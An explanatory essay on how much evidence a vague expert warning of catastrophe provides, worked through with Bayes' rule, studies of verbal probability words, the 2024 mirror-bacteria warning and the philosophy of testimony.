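# How much evidence a general warning of catastrophe from experts carries

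## What a general warning is and how its evidence is measured

Experts sometimes warn that a technology, a disease or a practice could end in catastrophe, and most people who hear them cannot check the reasoning. These listeners depend for their beliefs on what the experts tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Deciding how much to believe is hardest when the warning is broad. One broad warning came in 2023 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he urged governments and companies to confront the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

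The sentence still makes sense if you replace "AIs" with "engineered viruses", "nuclear weapons" or "self-copying nanomachines". It would sound absurd with "bicycles", so the wording does convey that the technology is powerful, but it doesn't help a listener tell one powerful technology from another. Anything the listener learns about AI in particular has to come from something other than the wording. This doesn't make the sentence false, since the warnings about AI and viruses may both be true.

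### General and specific warnings

A general warning is a statement that something may cause great harm, without any mechanism, size, date or condition that anyone could check. A specific warning includes at least a mechanism and an observable consequence, so it can turn out wrong. The hazard is the source of serious harm that the speaker says exists.

Most real warnings fall somewhere between the general and the specific. Suppose one engineer says that large dams are dangerous, and a second says that a particular dam could fail. A third reports that water is seeping under the dam's east end and carrying soil away, and that if the operators fill the reservoir before repairing it, the dam will probably give way within a year and flood three villages. The third engineer has named a mechanism, a condition, a date and a size. An inspection that found no seepage would count against this warning,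 and so would the dam holding for a year after the operators filled the reservoir without repairing it. No comparable finding would count against the first engineer's warning.

Accounting researchers have tried to measure how specific a warning is. Companies listed in the United States must describe their main risks in their annual reports. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) counted the names of people, places and organisations in those passages, along with sums of money, percentages, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than the same sentence with "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" in place of the names. Share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when the risk section was more specific. The researchers also compared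 the scores from 2006 filings with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the section was required, and found no relation, which makes it less likely that the score only reflects a lasting trait of the firms.

Counting names and figures is a crude way to judge whether a warning explains how the harm would happen, since a passage full of dates can still leave that out. Hope and colleagues found that firms with more to lose by informing their competitors wrote less specific warnings, so a vague speaker may know a good deal and have reasons to withhold it. A more specific warning is also not necessarily more frightening. In the experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, extra detail about the causes of a risk made investors more willing to invest because the event seemed more knowable, while detail about its consequences had a different effect.

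### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the listener gave to the hazard before hearing the warning, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the warning is if the hazard is real, divided by how probable it is if the hazard is not real.

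Suppose a listener thinks a hazard has a 2% chance of being real, and the field's leading experts would issue a broad warning 90 times in 100 if it were real and 60 times in 100 if it were not, because they worry easily or enjoy the attention. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, so a warning raises the listener's odds from 1:49 to 1.5:49, a probability of about 3%. In a more reticent field, the leading experts might warn 20 times in 100 if the hazard were real and twice in 100 if it were not. The ratio is then 10, and a warning raises the odds to 10:49, a probability of about 17%. Their warning is much stronger evidence, even though they would most likely have kept quiet in either case. For the more talkative experts, silence would be more informative than a warning. They would stay silent 10 times in 100 if the hazard were real and 40 times in 100 if it were not, a ratio of a quarter, so their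 silence would lower the probability from 2% to about 0.5%.

The prior does as much work as the ratio, and people who agree entirely about the experts can still end up far apart:

| Prior | Posterior at a ratio of 1 | Posterior at a ratio of 1.5 | Posterior at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 71% |

All of these numbers are the listener's own, including the likelihood ratio. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue this for jurors who hear forensic experts. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), they reject the common shortcut of multiplying the juror's prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio, because it departs from Bayes' rule. The juror has learned that the expert expressed a certain opinion, and must ask how likely the expert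 was to express it if each hypothesis were true. The same applies to an expert's strong conviction, which is one more fact about the expert. It may be very informative if this expert is seldom so sure and usually right.

### What the statement means and the fact that someone made it

A warning gives the listener two pieces of evidence that are easy to confuse. The first is the statement's content. The second is the fact that these people chose to make this statement about this technology when they could have said something else or nothing.

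Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use an old puzzle to show that the same true statement can be different evidence depending on how the speaker chose it. Of three prisoners, a, b and c, two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer answers "b". Judged by its content alone, the answer rules out b's survival and leaves two equally likely possibilities, so a's chance of living seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had a choice of names only if both b and c will die, in which case a lives. If he picks at random in that case, a's chance is still 1/3. If he says "b" whenever he can, a's chance does rise to 1/2. If he avoids saying "b" whenever he can, a is certain to die, because the jailer would say "b" only if c were going to live.

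So a listener who wants to use the answer has to know, or guess, what the speaker would have said in the other cases. Reasoning from content alone works only if the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every situation that fits it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather rarely. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when the listener does not know the speaker's rule for choosing what to say, which is roughly the position of someone reading a warning in the newspaper.

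The sentence about future AIs uses the word "could", so it fits both a world in which the hazard is real and one in which it is not. Its content alone therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the warning is evidence at all, nearly all of that evidence comes from the fact that experts issued it.

A statement that sounds uninformative can carry a lot of evidence. Firearms examiners who compare two cartridge cases sometimes report "inconclusive", which sounds like a refusal to say anything. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) examines how they used the word in a test with known answers. They reported "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons where the same gun had fired both cases, and in 735 of 2,180 where different guns had. The word was therefore about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. A juror who started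 at even odds that the same gun fired both cases, and who knew this record, would lower that probability to about 3% on hearing "inconclusive", whereas taking the word at face value would leave it at 50%.

A warning with almost no content can be informative in the same way if experts rarely give one. To judge how rare it is, it helps to compare what experts in different fields say about their own work. AI researchers' silence about dams means little, since people mostly warn about what they work on. But if dam engineers, virologists and chemists hardly ever signed a statement that their own work might kill everyone, and AI researchers did, a listener would learn something from how unusual that was, even if the statement contained almost no detail.

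### "Experts would say that about anything"

People often dismiss broad warnings by saying that experts give them whether or not the hazard is real. This objection is better than it sounds. In terms of Bayes' rule, it concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the warning if the hazard is not real. If that is about as high as the chance of hearing it if the hazard is real, the ratio is close to 1 and the warning should barely change the listener's estimate of the risk. But the objection depends on how often such experts give these warnings when nothing is wrong. Anyone who makes it without counting those cases is guessing, and so is anyone who replies that serious scientists never give such warnings when nothing is wrong.

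A calculation by Lund and Iyer illustrates how much can depend on the guess. Their imaginary juror, Alice, hears that a fingerprint examiner has declared a match. She assumes that he has some skill but knows nothing of his record, and puts the chance that he would declare a match at 8/15 if the print is the suspect's and 2/15 if it is not, a ratio of 4. Then she sees test results in which examiners declared a match in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. Her ratio rises to 358. Almost all of the change comes from the small number of false matches, which lowers her estimate for a print that is not the suspect's from 13% to about 0.2%. Her estimate for a print that is the suspect's rises only from 53% to about 61%.

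Nobody can test experts on catastrophe on four thousand questions with known answers. The nearest substitute is the much thinner record of past warnings. Lund and Iyer point out that without any record, a listener who starts from vague assumptions will end up with a ratio near 1 however strongly the expert speaks. That seems right as a starting point, but this ratio comes from ignorance, and even a modest amount of data ought to shift it. A listener who had counted the false alarms, meaning warnings of hazards that later proved not to exist, and found them as common as true warnings would have much firmer grounds for disregarding a new warning.

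It is almost right to dismiss the general warnings in company reports. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recalled in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that he and his fellow commissioners had expected two or three pages on whatever worries managers most. The risk section is now on average one of the longest in the annual report. The SEC's rule discourages generic risks, but listing them gives companies a defence against later lawsuits. Since 2020 the SEC has also required companies to put risks that could apply to any company under a separate heading, and a review on JD Supra, a legal news site, found that heading in the reports of 19 out of 30 companies. A reader who finds "natural disasters" there learns almost nothing, because the company would have printed the words whether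 or not it was unusually exposed. Scientists who sign a public statement don't have this legal motive, though they may have other motives, which have to be argued case by case.

### Weak evidence of a hazard is not evidence of safety

A ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence that the hazard is real. A listener who dismisses the warning altogether is treating the ratio as 1, which justifies keeping their estimate at the 2% they started with, but not lowering it to zero.

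People tend to mistakenly judge an outcome less likely when they are given weak evidence for it. As Brown University (2011) reported, the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that a bill in Congress offered buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, even though others who were shown the credit by itself rated it as evidence in favour. The effect persisted when participants chose between a certain $10 and $30 if the prediction came true. Sloman attributes this to people focusing on the cause in front of them and neglecting alternatives. Someone who hears a weak argument for a hazard could easily do the same and overlook other ways the harm might come about.

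A weak argument should lower belief in its conclusion when the person making it would have used a stronger one if they had it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment in which 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks were long or short on average, after a contestant with a known stake in the answer had shown them one stick. About two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their best stick. When the stick favoured the contestant's side only slightly, these participants leaned towards the opposite side, averaging about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. They had reasoned well, because a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. The other participants stayed at 50. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her coauthors give a similar Bayesian account of faint praise, such as a reference letter that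 mentions only the candidate's punctuality.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule. When a speaker who would have shown strong evidence if they had it shows only weak evidence, the likelihood ratio for their doing so is below 1, even if the evidence supports the claim when taken alone. It therefore matters whether the people giving a warning were trying to present their best case. An advocate who has an hour before a parliamentary committee and offers only generalities gives the committee some reason to doubt the claim. The same inference doesn't hold for a statement kept short on purpose, such as the single sentence on extinction risk from AI in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). According to the statement's preamble, its aim was to open up discussion.

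### The questions in order

A listener who wants to put a number on a general warning has to work through these questions:

1. What does the wording rule out? If it fits every outcome, all of the evidence is in the event.
2. Can the speakers know whether the hazard is real? If they can't, they are about as likely to warn in either case.
3. Would they have warned anyway, out of habit, interest or caution? The answer sets the lower half of the ratio.
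4. How many separate judgments lie behind the signatures? Multiplying one ratio per signer is legitimate only if the signers reached their views independently.
5. What probabilities do the speakers give when someone asks for numbers?
6. How often did comparable warnings in the past turn out to be right?
7. Given all that, how far should the prior move?

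## Working out what the wording rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper judged scientific theories by what they exclude. The more possible observations would contradict a theory, the more content it has, and a theory that fits every possible observation has none. The same holds for ordinary statements. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" fits any weather, while "it will rain here between three and four tomorrow" excludes most of what might happen.

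In 1952 the logicians Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap gave this idea a number. Their method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains it, starts from all the ways the world might be and finds the share of them, p, in which a statement is true. The statement's content in bits is then:

content = log2(1/p)

A claim carries one bit of information if it rules out half of the possible scenarios. A claim that is true in 90% of scenarios carries 0.15 bits, and one that is true in 5% carries 4.3 bits. If two claims are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other, their bits add up.

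Bar-Hillel and Carnap could get an exact count of scenarios because they worked with a tiny artificial language. With three properties that a thing may have or lack, there are 8 kinds of thing and 256 possible worlds. Nobody can count the scenarios for a real warning, so p has to be the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing it. The same warning can therefore have more content for one person than for another.

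Taken literally, "this technology could end humanity" rules out only the scenarios in which the technology can't do that. A listener who was already 90% sure that it could gains 0.15 bits of information by fully believing the warning. The dam engineer's warning, which names the seepage, the full reservoir, the year and the three villages, might fit 5% of the scenarios the listener had in mind, which would give the listener 4.3 bits.

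### More content does not mean more truth

The number of bits measures how much a listener would learn if the claim were true and they believed it, not whether the claim is true. Every detail the engineer adds excludes more scenarios and so makes the whole warning less probable. The detailed warning can't be more probable than the plain claim that this dam could fail, because the plain claim is true in every scenario where the detailed one is, and in others too.

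In the extreme case, a statement that contradicts itself rules out everything and has infinite content. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this and called such a statement "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi found this result unacceptable and proposed counting only true statements as information. The older measure is more useful for judging warnings, because the listener doesn't yet know whether the warning is true.

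*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 paper on how people express and interpret uncertainty, lists neglect of the conjunction rule among people's common errors. The rule is that a combined claim is never more probable than any of its parts. A vivid account of how a disaster would unfold may therefore seem more credible than a general warning that it could happen, even though the general warning is more likely to be true. The advantage of the specific account is that somebody can check it.

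### What people mean by "possible" and "likely"

Most warnings give the probability in words, which makes it hard to tell what they exclude. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the man, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

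Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as an example of the harm vague language can do.

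"Could" is even vaguer. Kent treated it as a synonym for "possible", which he wanted analysts to use for anything between certain and impossible, without implying any odds. But in a table of survey answers from the CIA, both analysts and the policy officials who read their reports most often took "could" to mean 50%, though some may have chosen 50% because they had no idea. Slides by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published by the bank Nomura, give a range of 2% to 56% for "it could happen". A reader might therefore take a warning that something could cause human extinction to mean a 2% chance or a 56% chance.

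Official definitions of probability words help readers only a little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities above 66% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from its reports and asked what probabilities the panel meant. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one of these studies, people's best estimates fell within the panel's range 21% of the time when they saw no definitions, 19% when they could consult a table, and 30% when the numbers appeared in brackets next to the words. On average, their estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were only ten percentage points apart, at 54% and 44%.

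Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, and eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant, and the researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when the official range is 5% to 20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover between them. The average overlap was 32% without definitions and 66% with numbers in brackets. A table of definitions that opened with a click raised it only to 39%, and about half the people offered the table never opened it. Experts who define their terms in an appendix should assume that most readers will miss the definitions.

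### How speakers and listeners use "can"

People who use "possible" and "can" tend to have extreme outcomes in mind. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova told people that a sample of laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked which duration was "certain" and which was "possible". For "possible" they chose values at or near the maximum, which few batteries reached. People usually take "unlikely" to mean a 10% to 40% chance, but Marie Juanchich and colleagues report that they also use it for outcomes beyond the maximum, which had not occurred.

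Listeners don't seem to allow for this. Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found in *Can > Will* that predictions of what "can" happen describe extreme outcomes, but that people think those outcomes are probable. The effect may be stronger for bad news. Filkuková and Teigen reported five experiments with statements about products such as cosmetics and drugs in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*. People judged harmful side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than the intended benefits.

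An expert who says that a technology could kill everyone may be describing the worst outcome they take seriously, while the audience hears that this outcome is fairly likely, which the expert never said. Applying the finding here is a guess, since many batteries have been tested and no technology has yet killed everyone. Still, it seems sensible to read "could" as describing the worst case, and to ask separately how likely that case is.

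### What is lost by rounding forecasts

Asking an expert for a number helps only if the number contains more information than a word would. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

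The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and checked how much accuracy this cost. With two categories, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, which is roughly what a reader learns from "we judge that this will happen". Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the scales of verbal probabilities that US intelligence analysts use. The measure of error was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The table gives the average increase in error:

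| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained individuals | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Trained groups | 49% | 18% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

Superforecasters are the 2% who performed best each year. A few questions inflate their average losses, but even their median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%. Coarse wording reduces the accuracy of the best forecasters most, because they can often justify a probability close to 0 or 100%. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625.

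Warnings of catastrophe usually concern small probabilities, where vague wording matters most. One expert may think a disaster has a 10% chance and another 0.1%, and both can honestly call it "unlikely".

Across all forecasters, though, the median error on the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above 86%, fell slightly when the researchers rounded them to seven categories. Only the superforecasters consistently lost accuracy from rounding at the extremes. The average forecast also came only 76 days before its question closed. The study is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but it doesn't show whether the difference between 1% and 3% means much when the event is decades away.

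### When it is reasonable to be vague

Kent wanted analysts to state odds, but he still saw a use for the word "possible" on its own. Sometimes an analyst knows only that an important event is neither certain nor impossible, and any number would be invented. Kent thought the word could then prompt readers to make contingency plans, unless the analyst had already mentioned so many trivial possibilities that readers had stopped paying attention. The US National Intelligence Council defended words on related grounds in 2007, writing that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". This argument has some merit, since people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident.

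An uncertain expert can give a wide range, such as "somewhere between 1% and 30%". This is plainly a rough estimate, but it still excludes most of the scale. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts resisted putting numbers next to their words, partly because readers might think someone had calculated the numbers. The analysts got used to the practice over the eight-year trial, which ended in 2011.

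Experts also have to choose between being right and being useful. Suppose that exactly 200 people will come to a party. The caterer would much rather hear "201", which is false, than "between 100 and 200", which is true. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster called this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses to a wide one that contains the answer. An expert who is afraid of being wrong can always widen a claim until nothing could refute it, so some methods of scoring experts reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones.

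A joint statement can include only what every signer accepts, so it usually commits the group to less than most of its members believe. Vague wording in a statement with hundreds of signatures is therefore poor evidence that the signers' own views are vague. But groups often say less than they could have agreed on. Every member of Kent's board believed that the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia was at least about 20%. They could all have signed a sentence saying so, which would have ruled out far more than "serious possibility" did.

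### The warning about mirror bacteria

A warning can be specific even when it has many authors and concerns something nobody has built. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

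In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics about the danger, and the group included researchers who had long hoped to create such bacteria. Their article came with a 300-page technical report, which McCarty and Moorhouse describe in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

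Their argument has several steps. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might slip past. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to, they could multiply and kill the host. Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have trouble attacking them. Each step commits the authors to something that could turn out to be false:

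| What Adamala and colleagues claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants | Mirror molecules provoke a normal immune response |
| They could grow in the wild on nutrients that have no handedness | Soil, water and body tissue contain too little of these nutrients |
| Natural viruses could not infect them, and many predators might not eat them | Common predators digest mirror cells readily |
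| Mirror antibiotics and similar countermeasures could protect only a small part of nature | Someone finds a countermeasure that spreads by itself and works |
| The ability to make them is probably at least ten years away and would take large investments | A small laboratory makes one in 2029 |
| Other methods can produce the useful molecules that mirror bacteria might make | A valuable drug turns out to need mirror bacteria |

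Researchers can test much of this without making a mirror bacterium. When the article appeared, experiments had already provided some evidence for the first claim by showing that mirror proteins resist the cutting that prepares them for immune recognition and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

The authors want no one to make mirror bacteria, or a full set of mirror genes or proteins from which someone could build them. But they propose no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for other purposes. Researchers are exploring some of these molecules as longer-lasting drugs, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains. The article wouldn't make sense if you replaced "mirror bacteria" with "engineered viruses".

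Even so, their gravest claim is general. They write that they "cannot rule out" a scenario in which mirror bacteria invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. On its own, this statement excludes almost nothing, and they give no probability for the scenario. Nearly all of the content is in the steps leading up to the claim.

### Replies, and where the matter stands in 2026

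Because the claims are separate, people can dispute one and accept the rest. In a news item, the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) describes defences that might still work. One is a part of the complement system (blood proteins that attack microbes) that is less sensitive to handedness. It is unclear whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could kill mirror ones. The AAI credits the point about complement to the scientists who gave the warning, so they had identified a weakness in their own case. Participants in a US National Academies workshop discussed whether the immune system would miss mirror organisms or only recognise them late, which could matter a great deal to an infected person.

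These doubts weaken the first claim in the table but don't refute it. Policymakers have been cautious too. The microbiologist David Relman, one of the 38 authors, told a forum that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had reviewed the call for a moratorium but not endorsed it, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*.

Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in late 2026. In June, Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. In November, Nield (2026) described a possible way to detect mirror life in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. Adamala and colleagues had suggested working on detection, among other things. The ten-year minimum they estimated ends in December 2034.

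Nield's headline contains a one-sentence version of the warning, that mirror life could end humanity. If researchers found that complement proteins destroy mirror bacteria, Adamala and colleagues would have to revise their argument. Someone who had asserted only the headline's claim could reply that the bacteria might end humanity another way.

A rough calculation illustrates the difference in content. Suppose a listener had given a 30% probability to the claim about immune defences, 50% to growth in the wild, 60% to the failure of countermeasures and 80% to the ten-year estimate. If the four claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 7%, so accepting them all would give the listener 3.8 bits of information. If the listener was already 90% sure that mirror life could end humanity, accepting the headline would give only 0.15 bits. But the same listener also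 starts out 93% sure that at least one of the four claims is wrong. The warning could still be right despite such an error. For example, the ten-year estimate could be wrong because the danger is closer than that.

Both versions come from the same concerns among scientists, and far more people will see the headline than the 300 pages. So a listener should check whether a longer document explains a one-sentence warning before dismissing it as empty.

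### Questions that make a general warning checkable

If there isn't one, the listener can ask the speaker for the missing parts. A speaker who can't supply all of them isn't necessarily bluffing, since even the mirror bacteria authors gave no probability. The questions are:

- What exactly would happen, and how many people would it harm?
- What steps would lead to it, and has anyone observed any of them?
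- Under what conditions would it happen, and by when?
- How probable is it, as a number or a range?
- Which similar technologies does the speaker consider safe, and what makes them different?
- What could someone discover, short of the disaster itself, that would make the speaker less worried?

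## Judging whether the speaker can know

A speaker who leaves some of those questions unanswered may still deserve belief. People learn most of what they know about medicine, history and distant countries without hearing the grounds for it, because they assume the person telling them is in a position to know. That assumption is much less safe for a warning of catastrophe, and philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before making it.

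### Must a speaker earn trust?

David Hume held that a listener needs evidence that other people's reports are reliable, though he thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than learning from them (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). The contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker wants evidence about the particular speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes this kind of view, on which the listener needs reasons to think that this person is reliable about this subject on this occasion, and those reasons can't rest on more testimony. For example, you can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because the last few times he said so, you went round and saw the puppy. Fricker worries that without such a requirement, it would be reasonable to believe any anonymous blogger you had no specific cause to doubt.

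Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, compared testimony to eyesight. He argued that nature has made people inclined to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when someone is untrustworthy, so we may rely on testimony until something gives us reason not to. Tyler Burge defends a modern version, in which we may accept a claim that we understand and that someone presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons against it. C. A. J. Coady adds that nobody could meet a general demand for evidence to support testimony. You would check what Alice says by asking Bill, and what Bill says by asking Carly, and you would never have time to verify enough of it yourself.

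Each view has trouble with some cases. Fricker's requirement looks too strict for a tourist who asks a stranger the way to the hotel. Burge's default looks too generous if you find a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently in English, in which they report that tigers ate some of their friends, because you have no reason to trust it even though you have no particular reason to doubt it.

On Fricker's view, a listener can't believe a forecast on the speaker's word alone if nobody can check it yet. But the listener doesn't have to conclude that the forecast is false.

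On Burge's view, a listener may start by believing the forecast, but can easily lose the right to do so. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Someone who describes the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet may be in much the same position as the blindfolded man. Believing experts by default also doesn't help once a second expert denies the forecast, because the listener can't believe both.

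For most disputed warnings, Burge and Fricker would both have the listener look for evidence about the speaker. They differ over an undisputed warning from a field with no track record, which Burge would let the listener accept and Fricker would not. Even then, if the warning is only that something "could" happen, the listener learns very little by accepting it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

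Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably prefer one of two rival experts without becoming an expert too. He lists five things the novice could look at for each expert: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track record. He wrote about choosing between rivals, but the same evidence bears on whether to believe a single speaker.

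Novices can seldom check an expert's premises or judge how well they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks novices can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth delivery is a much weaker sign, because a coach can teach it. A general warning gives the novice no such evidence, because it states no premises and contains nothing specific for a critic to rebut.

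*Agreement.* Other experts' support adds evidence only if they are more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. It adds none if they would have followed the first speaker regardless. If none of the experts who sign a warning can tell whether the hazard is real, more signatures don't add evidence either.

A doctorate in virology is good evidence that the holder understands viruses, because examiners were satisfied with their command of the field's methods and basic facts. No university examines people on their ability to foresee catastrophes, so a listener has to guess how much understanding viruses helps with that.

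A listener can consider a speaker's interests even when the warning is only one sentence long, because this only requires knowing who is speaking. Interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But evidence about interests mostly gives reasons for distrust, since a speaker with nothing to gain may still not know whether the warning is true.

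Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must know something that other people don't. Success is most impressive when there were many ways to be wrong, as when engineers found a series of steps that landed a spacecraft on the moon.

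A general warning also makes it hard to judge whether the speaker can know, because it sets no date by which anyone could check it. If a disaster does follow, a speaker who said only that one was possible may have been lucky, since there were only two options to choose from. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any record of such warnings can contain only false alarms and unresolved cases, however good the speakers are.

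Goldman points out that if some experts have proved their skill, it is reasonable to expect their untested students to have it too. This reasoning applies to doctors and mechanics. To apply it to warnings of catastrophe, someone would first have to find a teacher whose skill at predicting catastrophes has been tested.

A warning that comes with no argument and no record of past predictions lacks the two best kinds of evidence that the speakers can know whether it is true. Their credentials show a related skill, and neither their agreement nor their interests show that they can know. The listener could start a record by asking them for nearer-term predictions, such as what the technology will be able to do next year.

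### When the claim changes how far you trust the speaker

When people don't know a speaker's track record, they often judge the speaker by what the speaker says. Someone who tells you that the earth is flat loses credibility, even if you had no opinion of them before. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models of how to revise belief in a claim and trust in its source together.

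In the simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The listener doesn't know which. Let h be the probability the listener gives the claim beforehand, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source would assert the claim. After hearing it:

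belief in the claim = h × (r + (1 − r) × a) / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

trust in the source = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Suppose a hazard has a prior probability of 2%, a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable source warns half the time whether or not the hazard is real. In 1,000 such cases, the source is reliable in 500 and warns only in the 10 where the hazard is real. In the other 500, the source is unreliable and warns 250 times, 5 of them correctly. Of the 260 warnings, 15 are correct and 10 come from a reliable source. A warning therefore raises the listener's belief in the hazard from 2% to about 6% and lowers their trust in the source from 50% to about 4%.

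| Prior belief in the claim | Belief after hearing it | Trust in the source, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 20% | 43% | 29% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

The loss of trust carries over to other subjects. The first warning had a likelihood ratio of 3, but a later, unrelated claim from the same source has a ratio of only about 1.08.

The bottom row is a reason to be wary of general warnings, because speakers gain trust by saying what the listener already thinks, without having shown any knowledge. Vague speakers are also less likely to be wrong, since detail makes a claim less probable. An audience may therefore put less trust in an expert who explains an unfamiliar mechanism than in a colleague who says that powerful technologies could be dangerous.

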